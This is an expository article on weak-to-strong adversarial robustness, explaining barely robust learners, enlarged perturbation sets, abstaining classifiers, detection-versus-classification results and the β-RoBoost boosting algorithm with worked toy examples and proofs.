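# Weak-to-strong adversarial robustness: when robustness on a fraction of inputs can be extended to nearly all of them

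## What is the difference between being robust on some inputs and on nearly all of them?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. A changed input that produces a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. Classifiers that score very well on ordinary data can have adversarial examples very near most of that data, and the training methods meant to prevent this usually protect only some of it. The question in weak-to-strong adversarial robustness is whether a training procedure whose classifiers withstand small changes on a fraction of inputs can be used to build a classifier that withstands them on nearly all inputs.

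Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, made small changes to a photograph of a dog so that Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, described a tabby cat lying on the stone steps in the photograph. No pixel changed by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, or 1.6%. They had full access to the model and searched for pixel changes that would bring its internal representation of the dog picture close to its representation of a cat picture, region by region.

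The attack did not always work this well. Over 469 pairs of pictures, the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the old one was in 38.2% of cases. With half the permitted change the figure was 8.7%, and with four times as much it was 72%. So vulnerability depends on the picture and on how much the attacker may alter it. The remaining pictures are not necessarily safe, since a better attack might succeed on them. In the theory that follows, a classifier is robust at an input only if no permitted change works, including changes nobody has found.

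### Perturbation sets, errors and robust regions

The classifier h is a predictor, meaning a fixed function that assigns a label to every possible input. One training run produces h. Each input x is drawn at random from a distribution D, and c(x) is its true label.

The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that an adversary may substitute for x. For the dog photograph, this means every picture in which each pixel is within 4 brightness steps of the original. U(x) is often a ball, meaning all points within some distance γ of x, but the theory works with any rule that assigns a set of substitutes to each input.

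Natural error is the probability that h mislabels an input nobody has touched:

Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

Robust risk is the probability that an input has at least one allowed perturbation that h mislabels:

R_U(h; D) = Pr[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x)].

The prediction on the perturbed input is compared with the label of the original x, since a dog with invisible noise added is still a dog. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) still uses the same quantity.

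A model's robust risk can be far higher than its ordinary error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of them. When they shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction, the error was 99%. The worst perturbation can be computed exactly for a linear model, so 99% is the robust risk on those digits and not just the success rate of one attack.

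The robust region leaves the true label out altogether. It is the set of inputs on whose whole perturbation set h gives one unchanging label, right or wrong:

Rob_U(h) = {x : h(z) = h(x) for every z in U(x)}.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "robust" at x if its label stays constant nearby, and "astute" if that label is also correct. Much of the literature uses "robust" for both properties, which causes confusion because the theorems below depend on the distinction.

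### Ten inputs on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and D picks one of 10, 20, 30, …, 100 with equal probability. The true label is A below 55 and B at 55 or above. An adversary may move an input by up to 2 in either direction.

Let h be a predictor that switches from A to B at 45 instead of 55 and also gives the wrong label at eight isolated points: 11, 21, 31, 43, 61, 71, 81 and 93. The table lists its behaviour at each input for moves of up to 2 and up to 4.

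| Input | True label | Label from h | Nearest change of label | Constant within 2? | Constant within 4? | Correct throughout 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | A | A | at 11 | no | no | no |
| 20 | A | A | at 21 | no | no | no |
| 30 | A | A | at 31 | no | no | no |
| 40 | A | A | at 43 | yes | no | yes |
| 50 | A | B | below 45 | yes | yes | no |
| 60 | B | B | at 61 | no | no | no |
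| 70 | B | B | at 71 | no | no | no |
| 80 | B | B | at 81 | no | no | no |
| 90 | B | B | at 93 | yes | no | yes |
| 100 | B | B | at 93 | yes | yes | yes |

The natural error of h is 1/10, because h mislabels only 50. For moves of up to 2, the robust region contains 40, 50, 90 and 100, so its probability is 4/10. The robust risk is 7/10, because six inputs have a bad point within reach and h already mislabels 50 without any move. For moves of up to 4, the robust region shrinks to 50 and 100, with probability 2/10.

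A predictor that always answers B has a robust region of probability 1 for any perturbation set, because no perturbation can change its label. Its natural error and robust risk are both 1/2. Its robust risk is therefore lower than that of h, even though h gets nine of the ten inputs right. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) contains a similar example, in which a classifier that always outputs "positive" has the best possible robust error but a large natural error. A measure of stability therefore needs to be paired with a separate measure of accuracy.

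At the input 50, h is stable but wrong. Anyone who trusted h wherever its label stayed constant within 4 would trust it at 50 and at 100, and would be wrong half the time, even though h errs on only a tenth of all inputs.

### Why the question is about learners

Robustness at 50 and 100 implies nothing about the other eight inputs. We could change h in any way near those eight, and it would still be robust on the same 20% of inputs. Similarly, a real network that is robust on 10% of its inputs is already fixed, and nothing in it can be used to get robustness on the other 90%.

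A learner, unlike a single predictor, is a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a predictor, so it can be run again on examples from the eight inputs where h was not robust to moves of 4. Suppose the learner guarantees that, for any distribution, the robust region of its predictor has probability at least 0.2. Then the new predictor must be robust on at least 1.6 of the eight remaining inputs, which means at least two. Each repetition produces a predictor that is robust on some of the inputs that still remain. Combining the predictors is a further problem, since an adversary can also try to fool the rule that combines them.

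Such a guarantee has three parameters: the smallest probability β that the robust region may have, the largest permitted error ε, and the permitted probability δ that the whole run fails. The definition must allow for failure because the learner sees only a random sample. Ten independent draws from the inputs above will all have label A about once in a thousand runs, and no procedure could tell from that sample where B begins.

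Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, put these numbers into two definitions. A learner (β, ε, δ)-barely-robustly learns a labelling c, with respect to U⁻¹(U), if there is a sample size m, which may depend on β, ε and δ, with the following property. For every distribution D on which c itself has zero robust risk, m random examples from D with their labels under c lead the learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, to a predictor ĥ such that

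Pr[ĥ(x′) = ĥ(x) for every x′ in U⁻¹(U)(x)] ≥ β, and

Pr[ĥ(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε.

Here U⁻¹(U)(x) is the enlarged perturbation set, the set of all inputs that share at least one allowed perturbation with x. For balls of radius γ, it is the ball of radius 2γ. In the toy example, it allows moves of up to 4. The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the examples and any randomness in the learner.

A learner (ε, δ)-robustly learns c with respect to U, and so counts as strongly robust, if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D of the same kind, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor ĥ with

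R_U(ĥ; D) = Pr[there is a z in U(x) with ĥ(z) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε.

The two guarantees differ in what they require of the labels as well as in the fraction of inputs they cover. A barely robust learner must keep its label constant over the enlarged perturbation set on a fraction β of inputs, which may be tiny. Its labels there can be wrong, limited only by a bound ε on its overall natural error. A strongly robust learner must give the correct label throughout the ordinary perturbation set on all but a fraction ε of inputs, so here ε bounds the robust risk instead. Blum and colleagues care most about β well below one half and use 10% as their running example.

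### Every distribution on which the true labelling is robust

Both definitions require D to be robustly realizable, meaning that the true labelling has zero robust risk on it. (Montasser's version is relative to a class of predictors, which must contain members with robust risk arbitrarily close to zero.) This assumption rules out two inputs of different classes that can be perturbed to the same point, because any label at that point would be wrong for one of them. In the toy example, the closest inputs with different labels are 50 and 60. Moves of up to 2 cannot bring them to the same point, but with moves of up to 5 both could reach 55.

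For image data, Blum and colleagues base the assumption on measurements by Yang and colleagues, who computed the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. Distance here means the largest change in any pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after three bad examples were removed. Experimenters usually allow perturbations of 0.031 on both datasets. One of the problems in SVHN was an image that occurred twice with different labels, and strictly speaking, a single such case breaks the assumption.

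These are distances between images in a finite collection, and the distribution behind the collection could contain closer pairs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) takes the opposite view and offers a proof that the data distribution makes some robust error irreducible, and that this error exceeds the Bayes error, which is the error that even the best possible predictor makes on unperturbed inputs. The disagreement is partly about what is being measured. Yang and colleagues concede that the classes might come close together in the limit of infinite data, but argue that close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. That seems a fair defence of the assumption as an approximation for clean benchmarks at the usual perturbation sizes, but it would be much weaker for data with doubtful labels. Blum and colleagues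 note that an existing reduction extends their equivalence to distributions that are not robustly realizable, but the resulting algorithm is no longer efficient.

It also matters that the guarantee holds for every distribution, because rerunning a learner on its failures changes the distribution it faces, and a guarantee for only the original D would no longer apply. The change preserves realizability, since discarding inputs cannot create a new conflict between the ones that remain.

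A result about ordinary accuracy shows what goes wrong without this requirement. *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988) takes a classification problem that is intractable under a standard cryptographic assumption and adds two special inputs with known labels, each with 1% of the probability of its class. A learner that memorises these two inputs and guesses at random on everything else is right 50.5% of the time, slightly better than chance. Nothing can raise its accuracy much further, because classifying the other inputs is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Similarly, a learner might be robust on the same easy tenth of the data in every run, but on nothing once that tenth is removed.

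### The precedent: boosting accuracy

Kearns asked whether a task that has a learner only slightly better than guessing on every distribution must also have an efficient learner of arbitrarily high accuracy. He called this the hypothesis boosting problem. Running the weak learner many times on the same data and taking a majority vote doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Kearns constructed a case in which at least 99% of the runs make the same mistake, so the majority vote is wrong too.

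He did find a special case that works. Suppose a learner's predictors are right on all positive examples and on a small share of the negative ones. The learner can be retrained, seeing only those negative examples that every earlier predictor got wrong, and each new predictor will get some of them right. The 2022 work uses the same strategy for robustness instead of accuracy.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, answered yes to the general question. His construction trains three predictors: one on the original distribution, one on a mixture in which the first predictor is right exactly half the time, and one on the inputs where those two disagree. Their majority vote reduces an error of α to at most 3α² − 2α³, so 40% becomes at most 35.2%. Applying the construction repeatedly to its own output makes the error arbitrarily small. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning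 Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the nested votes with a combination of many predictors, each trained on a different set of examples, and showed that no method could succeed with fewer predictors.

Blum and colleagues asked whether boosting can also increase robustness, say from 10% of the distribution to 90%. Older boosting algorithms do not directly solve this problem because they need a learner that beats a coin flip, and a learner whose predictors are robust on a tenth of the inputs may have a robust risk near 90%. Ordinary boosting does apply to robust risk if the predictors are robust on more than half the inputs and have small enough natural error, but robustness below one half requires a different algorithm.

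"Weak" and "strong" are used here as they are in this literature. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase in its title for a different subject, the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model.

### The short answer

Robustness on a fraction of inputs, however small, can be extended to nearly all inputs if the learner meets two conditions on every robustly realizable distribution.

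The partial robustness must hold against the enlarged perturbation set. When the perturbation sets are balls, a learner meant to protect against changes of size γ must produce predictors that are stable against changes of size 2γ on a fraction β of the inputs. Stability against changes of size γ alone may not help at all. Theorem 6 of Blum and colleagues gives a family of tasks where a learner achieves this stability on half the inputs with no natural error, but no learner can guarantee a robust risk below one half.

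Natural errors must also be rare compared with β. A learner with β = 10% and a natural error of 10% could be wrong on its entire robust region, as h was at 50. Theorem 1 requires a natural error of at most βε/2, where ε is the target robust risk. Going from robustness on 10% of inputs to a robust risk of 10% therefore requires a natural error of at most 0.5% in each run, and the number of runs is ln(2/ε)/β, or about 30. A second layer of ordinary boosting relaxes the requirement to β/6, here about 1.7%, however small the target robust risk (Corollary 2).

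## Why does a guarantee for a larger perturbation set help with a smaller one?

When a classifier receives an input z, the defender does not know whether an adversary altered it or which original input x it came from, but the correct answer is still the label of x. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) illustrate this in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* with a firm that awards bonuses based on employees' records. A manager can round an employee's hours up or down, and the firm sees only the altered record, but it should make the decision that the true record calls for. The firm knows which alterations are possible, so it can work out which true records could have produced the one it received.

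### From possible originals to the enlarged set

The set of possible originals of z is the inverse of the perturbation set:

U⁻¹(z) = {x : z is in U(x)}.

If an adversary can change a number by up to 1, a received 5 could originally have been any number from 4 to 6. This set of possible originals, U⁻¹(5), is the same as U(5), the set of numbers the adversary could turn 5 into. U⁻¹(z) equals U(z) for balls, and for any other rule under which x can become z exactly when z can become x.

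Now suppose that the original is x and the adversary picks some z from U(x). The defender has to consider every member of U⁻¹(z). One of them is x, and the others are inputs x′ that an adversary could also have turned into z. Collecting these candidates over every z that the adversary might pick gives the enlarged perturbation set:

U⁻¹(U)(x) = the union of U⁻¹(z) over all z in U(x) = {x′ : U(x) and U(x′) have a point in common}.

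The adversary may be unable to turn x into many of these inputs, but they matter because a defender could mistake x for them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, had already used this set for learners that see their test inputs before labeling any of them. Feige and colleagues represented a similar relation as a graph that joins a positive and a negative input whenever an adversary can turn both into the same corrupted input. The defender has to accept errors on at least one input in each pair. The best policy accepts errors on a smallest set that includes at least one input from every pair, and this set is empty when the distribution is robustly realizable.

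For balls, the radius doubles from γ to 2γ because of the triangle inequality. If x and x′ share a perturbation z, each is within γ of z, so they are within 2γ of each other. Conversely, if x′ is within 2γ of x, the point halfway between them is within γ of both, so they share it as a perturbation. The converse needs a halfway point, which exists for the usual ways of measuring changes to an image but not for every notion of distance. For example, if inputs are whole numbers and γ is 1.5, an adversary can move an input by at most 1, so the enlarged set extends to a distance of 2 instead of 3.

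More generally, suppose an adversary can add any vector from a fixed set B, so that U(x) = x + B. If z = x + v and z = x′ + w, with v and w in B, then x′ = x + v − w. If B is symmetric, meaning that it contains −w whenever it contains w, the enlarged set is x + B + B, which is everything the adversary can reach from x with two allowed changes in a row. For example, if the adversary can alter up to five pixels, the enlarged set allows up to ten.

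Blum and colleagues think of the enlarged set as doubling the adversary's power, and write that they do not yet know of a U for which it is much larger than U. One degenerate example is an adversary that can either leave a picture alone or replace it with a blank. Each perturbation set then has at most two members, but the enlarged set contains every picture, because any two pictures share the blank. This learning problem is uninteresting, since the distribution is robustly realizable only if essentially all pictures have the same label.

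The rule can also be asymmetric. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the example of an adversary who inserts words into a text, so that the defender has to consider deletions. If the adversary may insert one word, a defender who receives "good old film" has to consider "old film", "good film", "good old" and the unchanged text. "Old film" is in the enlarged set of "good film" because both can become "good old film", although no insertion turns one into the other. Stability over the enlarged set therefore includes stability when a word is replaced, which this adversary cannot do. "Bad film" is in the enlarged set too, because both reviews can become "good bad film", and no classifier can then be right about both.

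### The abstaining classifier

Blum and colleagues wrap a predictor h in an abstaining classifier, G_h, which applies h to every possible original of z and answers only if all the labels agree:

G_h(z) = y, if h(x′) = y for every x′ in U⁻¹(z);

G_h(z) = no answer, otherwise.

Their Lemma 3 says what this achieves. Suppose that the robust region of h for the enlarged set has probability at least β. Then

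Pr[G_h(z) = h(x) for every z in U(x)] ≥ β, and

Pr[for every z in U(x), G_h(z) is either h(x) or no answer] = 1.

To prove the bound of β, take any x in that robust region and any z in U(x). Every x′ in U⁻¹(z) shares the perturbation z with x, so x′ lies in the enlarged set of x. Since h gives that whole set one label, h(x′) = h(x) for every such x′, and G_h outputs h(x) on z. This holds for every z in U(x), and the robust region has probability at least β.

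The statement that holds with probability 1 requires no robustness. For any x and any z in U(x), x is by definition one of the possible originals of z. If G_h outputs y at z, then h assigns y to every possible original of z, including x, so y = h(x).

Robustness for the enlarged set U⁻¹(U) is also necessary to prevent an adversary from making G_h abstain. If x is outside the robust region of h for this set, some x′ shares a perturbation z with x, and h labels x′ differently from x. Both are possible originals of z, so an adversary can make G_h abstain by submitting z in place of x. The inputs on which no adversary can make G_h abstain are therefore exactly those in the robust region of h for U⁻¹(U).

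Neither half of the lemma involves the true label, because G_h reproduces h(x) whether h(x) is right or wrong. The lemma still implies that an adversary can make G_h give a wrong answer only on inputs that h mislabels when they are unperturbed. Suppose h has a robust region of 10% for the enlarged set and a natural error of 0.5%. G_h gives the right answer on at least 9.5% of inputs, whatever the adversary does. The adversary can obtain a wrong answer on at most 0.5% of inputs and force an abstention on at most 90%.

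Robustness to the ordinary perturbation set does not give the same protection against abstention. In the earlier example with ten inputs and moves of up to 2, h labels everything within 2 of the input 40 correctly but mislabels 43. If an adversary moves 40 to 41, then 43 is also a possible original, so G_h abstains even though h is right at 41. G_h cannot rule out 43 because it uses no information about which inputs the distribution produces.

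### Two points on a line

A smaller example shows the benefit and the drawback of abstaining. Inputs are numbers, and the distribution produces 0 (labelled negative) or 3 (labelled positive) with equal probability. An adversary may move an input by up to γ = 1, so 0 can move anywhere from −1 to 1, and 3 anywhere from 2 to 4. The true labelling switches from negative to positive at 1.5, so its robust risk is zero.

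The predictor h labels inputs of 0.5 or more positive and inputs below 0.5 negative. It classifies both inputs correctly when they are unperturbed, but an adversary can move 0 to 0.8, which h labels positive. Its robust risk is 1/2.

The original of a received z can be anywhere from z − 1 to z + 1. This range contains inputs with both labels whenever z − 1 is below 0.5 and z + 1 is at least 0.5, so G_h abstains when −0.5 ≤ z < 1.5.

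| Original input | Received z | Possible originals | Label from h at z | Answer of G_h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.8 | −1.8 to 0.2 | negative | negative |
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | negative | none |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 | positive (wrong) | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 | positive | positive |
| 3 | 4 | 3 to 5 | positive | positive |

The enlarged set of 3 runs from 1 to 5, where h always predicts positive, so G_h answers correctly on every perturbation of 3. The enlarged set of 0 runs from −2 to 2 and crosses the switch at 0.5. An adversary can therefore make G_h abstain near 0, and G_h abstains even on the unperturbed input 0. In return, G_h avoids h's wrong answer at 0.8, and a second predictor trained on the input 0 can supply the missing answer.

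No single predictor could be correct and stable over the enlarged sets of both inputs, because it would have to label every point from −2 to 2 negative and every point from 1 to 5 positive, and these ranges overlap. Robustness to the enlarged set can therefore be impossible to achieve on every input, even when the task allows perfect robustness to the ordinary set. This is one reason to require it on only a fraction of inputs.

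Wrapping can also make a good predictor worse. A predictor that switches at 1.5, like the true labelling, has zero robust risk, but its wrapped version abstains from 0.5 up to 2.5. An adversary can make the wrapped version abstain on both inputs by moving 0 to 1 or 3 to 2. The abstaining classifier is useful as part of a larger construction, where another part can give an answer when it abstains.

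### Checking every possible original

A ball contains too many points to run h on each one, so in practice G_h needs a certificate, which is a proof that h's label does not change within a stated distance of z. In the standard use of certificates, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, the defender tries to certify the prediction at the input it receives, uses the prediction if certification succeeds, and abstains otherwise. Certification can fail even where the label is constant, so this version of G_h may abstain more often than the definition requires, but any answer it gives still equals h(x).

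Certifying a large network's answers takes a lot of computation. In one experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing, which labels an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it, needed 2,000 runs of an ImageNet network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replaced the certification step with a test that takes a single run. This test approved 56% of images, against 70% for the full certificate, and its guarantee holds only on average. They set it so that the probability of approving a label that an adversary has flipped was at most 5% over future inputs. The test therefore gives up the "probability 1" in Lemma 3. That loss could matter a great deal to a method that combines the answers of thirty abstaining classifiers, because each one could contribute its own errors.

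### Detecting an attack and classifying it correctly

The same factor of two links classifiers that may reject suspicious inputs to classifiers that must always answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a classifier with a reject option a detector. Its robust risk with detection at distance r is the probability, over unperturbed inputs x, that it fails to label x correctly or gives a wrong label to some point within r of x. The detector may reject perturbed inputs without penalty, but rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything errs on every input.

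Theorem 4 holds for any metric. Suppose a detector has natural error p, counting rejections as errors, and robust risk with detection q at distance 2γ. Then there is an explicit construction of a classifier, with no reject option, that has natural error at most p and robust risk at most q at distance γ. (Tramèr writes ε and ε/2 for the two distances.)

The classifier first runs the detector on the received input z and outputs the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the ball of radius γ around z for any point the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that point. If there is no such point, it guesses.

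Suppose the detector is robust at distance 2γ on an input x, and let z be within γ of x. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct. If it rejects z, the search will find a point within γ of z that the detector accepts, because x is such a point. Any point the search finds is within 2γ of x, so the detector labels it correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

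The search makes the classifier computationally inefficient. When the detector is a neural network, finding an accepted point in the ball is a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution in general, and a search that stops early may miss an accepted point. The construction needs no further training data because it uses the detector unchanged and adds computation only when it classifies an input.

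Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Of 14 detection defences, 12 reported results that implied a computationally inefficient classifier far more robust than the best known ones. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues reported 75% robust accuracy with detection at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. The detectors' results could still be correct, because unlimited computation might conceivably make a classifier that robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Stronger attacks did later break several of these defences.

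Theorem 5 goes the other way. It converts a classifier with robust risk q at distance γ into a detector whose natural error is at most q and whose robust risk with detection at distance 2γ is also at most q. The detector rejects z if the classifier gives any point within γ of z a different label from z. When the perturbation sets are balls, this detector is the abstaining classifier G_h. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) define it with nearly the same formula as Blum and colleagues.

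But Lemma 3 and Tramèr's Theorem 5 give different guarantees for G_h. Lemma 3 assumes that h's label is stable within 2γ of x, and concludes that G_h gives a label on every perturbation of size up to γ. Theorem 5 assumes that h is correct within γ of x, and concludes that G_h is correct at x and never wrong within 2γ of it, though it may abstain at perturbed points. The predictor that switches at 1.5 is an example of the second guarantee. Its wrapped version labels 0 and 3 correctly when they are unperturbed, and perturbations of up to 2 can make it abstain but cannot produce a wrong label.

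The proof of Theorem 5 uses a point halfway between x and the perturbed input, so the theorem does not hold for every metric, despite its wording. Lemma 3 uses no distances, so it also covers attacks such as overwriting a square patch of an image. Tramèr left this case open because patch size does not obey the triangle inequality. For this attack, the enlarged set contains the images that differ from x in at most two patches. The argument for Theorem 4 also carries over if the classifier searches U⁻¹(z) for an accepted input and the detector is robust over the enlarged set, since x is in U⁻¹(z) and everything else in U⁻¹(z) is in the enlarged set of x.

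Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too computationally demanding to deploy. They instead reject inputs with a small margin, the gap between the network's two highest scores. If the scores can change only at a limited rate, a small perturbation that flips the label must leave a small margin. This method also rejects clean inputs that have small margins. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images. After adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of successful attacks.

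None of these conversions increases the fraction of inputs on which a predictor is robust. Theorem 4 converts a detector that is robust on 10% of inputs into a classifier that is guaranteed to be robust on the same 10%. On the other 90%, the classifier outputs a label that may be wrong, with no sign that it is unreliable. G_h instead abstains on many of those inputs, so another predictor can answer them.

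## How does the boosting algorithm extend robustness from a fraction to nearly everything?

Blum and colleagues train additional predictors to handle the inputs on which an abstaining classifier may give no answer. Their algorithm, β-RoBoost, trains each new predictor only on examples that no earlier predictor protects, wraps it in an abstaining classifier, and repeats until few such inputs remain. The result is a cascade, a list of abstaining classifiers whose output comes from the first one that doesn't abstain.

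### The steps of β-RoBoost

An input is covered if it lies in the robust region, for the enlarged perturbation set, of at least one predictor trained so far. The algorithm uses β, the target robust risk ε and the permitted failure probability δ to compute the number of rounds, T = ⌈ln(2/ε)/β⌉, and the number of examples per round, m. Then it does the following.

1. Draw m labelled examples from D and run the learner on them to get a predictor h₁.
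2. Draw fresh examples from D and throw away the covered ones until m uncovered examples remain.
3. Run the learner on those m examples to get the next predictor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T predictors, or until uncovered inputs are so rare that step 2 uses up a budget of 4m/ε draws.
5. Output the cascade G₁, G₂, …, where G_t is the abstaining classifier built from h_t.

The number m is the larger of the sample size that the learner needs for its own guarantee and 4 ln(2T/δ). For T = 30 rounds and δ = 5%, the second quantity is only about 28, so m will normally be the first.

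Step 2 needs fresh examples because the learner fitted h₁ to the old ones. The old examples that h₁ leaves uncovered are not a random sample of all uncovered inputs, and the learner's guarantee holds only for random samples.

In a cascade, one predictor that is robust on an input is enough to classify it correctly, provided that no earlier classifier answers wrongly. A majority vote would work poorly because some inputs may have only one such predictor out of thirty. If every classifier in the cascade abstains, the algorithm can output any label, because the proof already counts such inputs as errors.

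The published pseudocode differs from step 4 in allowing 4/ε draws for each example and giving up as soon as one example takes longer. This would often stop the algorithm too soon. With ε = 0.1 and 5% of inputs still uncovered, about one example in eight takes more than 40 draws, so a round that needs hundreds of examples would almost certainly fail. The proof supports a budget of 4m/ε for the whole round.

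### Checking whether an example is covered

Step 2 can be hard because, to discard an example x, the algorithm must verify that some earlier predictor gives one label to the whole enlarged set of x. When the perturbation sets are balls of radius γ, this requires a certificate at radius 2γ. By round 30, there are 29 earlier predictors to check for each example drawn.

The check is easy for a linear predictor, which labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. With Euclidean balls, the check compares the distance from x to the boundary with 2γ. Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), shows that linear predictors also have an efficient check for other perturbation sets whenever there is an efficient separation oracle, a routine that either confirms that z is an allowed perturbation of x or returns a flat boundary with z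 on one side and the allowed perturbations on the other. Even computing whether a linear predictor errs somewhere on a given perturbation set requires an approximate version of that routine.

Neural networks have no such simple formula. Blum and colleagues do not cover certification, but they argue that any efficient method of robust learning needs it, since a learner that cannot certify a predictor cannot compute its robust loss. In practice, people train networks without certificates by running attacks on them during training. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* points out that no formal guarantee is known for how well the resulting robustness carries over to new inputs.

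The two substitutes for an exact check, an attack and a certificate, err in opposite directions. If an experimenter attacks h₁ at x and treats x as covered when the label does not change, a weak attack would remove inputs that no predictor protects. Later rounds would not train on those inputs, and their probability could add directly to the robust risk. A cautious certificate instead keeps some covered examples in the training set. The proof still holds if certification at radius 2γ succeeds on a fraction β of the inputs in every round and certification at radius γ then succeeds at every perturbation of those inputs, so that the cascade answers there.

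### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 holds for any perturbation set and any number of labels. It assumes that, on every robustly realizable distribution, the learner fails with probability at most δ/2T and otherwise returns a predictor whose robust region for the enlarged perturbation set has probability at least β and whose natural error is at most βε/2. β-RoBoost then calls the learner at most T times and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a cascade with robust risk at most ε for the intended perturbation set.

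Let p_t be the probability that an input from D is still uncovered after t rounds, with p₀ = 1. Let D_t be the distribution of the examples that the algorithm keeps in round t, which is D restricted to the inputs still uncovered after t − 1 rounds. The learner's guarantee applies to D_t, so h_t covers at least a fraction β of these inputs, and at most a fraction 1 − β of them stay uncovered:

p_t ≤ (1 − β) p_{t−1} ≤ (1 − β)^t.

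Suppose the cascade answers wrongly at some z in U(x). Either x is uncovered at the end, which has probability p_T, or some round s is the first whose predictor covers x. In the second case, G_s answers on every perturbation of x by Lemma 3, so the answer at z comes from some G_t with t ≤ s. Lemma 3 also implies that this answer equals h_t(x), the label that h_t gives to the unperturbed input. Since the answer is wrong, h_t makes a natural error at x. The input x was still uncovered when the learner trained h_t, because t ≤ s and no round before s covers x.

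By choosing z, the adversary can therefore influence which predictor decides, but not the label which that predictor contributes. Every successful attack on a covered input needs a natural error by some h_t on an input that was uncovered at the start of round t. Let ε′ be the bound on the learner's natural error. These errors have probability at most ε′ under D_t, and so at most ε′p_{t−1} under D. Adding them up over the rounds gives

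robust risk ≤ ε′(p₀ + p₁ + … + p_{T−1}) + p_T

≤ ε′(1 + (1 − β) + … + (1 − β)^{T−1}) + (1 − β)^T

≤ ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

The last line holds because the geometric series sums to at most 1/β. With ε′ = βε/2, the first term is ε/2. Since 1 − β is at most e^{−β}, running T = ln(2/ε)/β rounds makes the second term at most ε/2, so the robust risk is at most ε. If the algorithm stops early because uncovered inputs have a probability below ε/2, that probability replaces the second term and the same bound holds.

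The algorithm can fail in two ways. First, the learner can fail in at least one of its T runs, which happens with probability at most T × δ/(2T) = δ/2. Second, the algorithm can exhaust its budget by bad luck while more than ε/2 of the inputs are uncovered. Collecting m examples from a region of probability p takes m/p draws on average, and the probability of needing more than twice that many is at most e^{−m/4}. The choice of m makes this at most δ/(2T) in each round, or δ/2 over all the rounds, so the algorithm fails with probability at most δ.

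### Where the proof needs every distribution

The proof relies on the guarantee holding for every distribution when it applies the guarantee to D_t. It uses at most T distributions, but nobody can list them in advance because D_2 depends on which inputs h₁ covers, and D_3 also depends on h₂.

The guarantee on natural error has to hold on each D_t too, because errors could otherwise be concentrated in the inputs that remain. If a predictor has a natural error of 0.5% on D and only 5% of inputs are uncovered, those errors could make up a tenth of D_t. Theorem 1 therefore requires a natural error of 0.5% on D_t itself, so the learner has to be as accurate on the inputs that no earlier predictor covered as it was on the original mixture.

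Natural errors in later rounds add little to the robust risk because they can occur on fewer inputs. If each round has a natural error of 0.5%, errors in round 30 can occur on at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, of the inputs, so that round adds at most 0.024 percentage points to the robust risk. If every round counted fully, thirty rounds would add up to 15%, which is more than the target of 10%. This weighting is why the first term of the bound is ε′/β instead of ε′T.

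If every natural error falls inside the robust region of the predictor that makes it, the ratio ε′/β is the share of newly covered inputs that the cascade will always get wrong. With β = 10% and ε′ = 0.5%, this share is one in twenty.

### The numbers for a tenth

For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, with about 30 rounds and a natural error of at most 0.005 in each, the bound on the robust risk is

0.005/0.1 + 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.050 + 0.042 = 0.092.

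The algorithm uses at most 4Tm/ε examples in total, which is 1,200 times the sample that the learner needs for a single run. A single run already needs a large sample, because the learner must reach a natural error of 0.5% and, if δ is 5%, a failure probability of about one in 1,200.

The factor of 1,200 is pessimistic because it assumes that every round uses the full 40m draws, although the early rounds discard very few. If each round covers exactly a tenth of what is left, the expected number of draws is m(1 + 1/0.9 + … + 1/0.9²⁹), or about 203m. Labelled examples are the main expense in many applications, so a factor of 200 would still be a serious obstacle.

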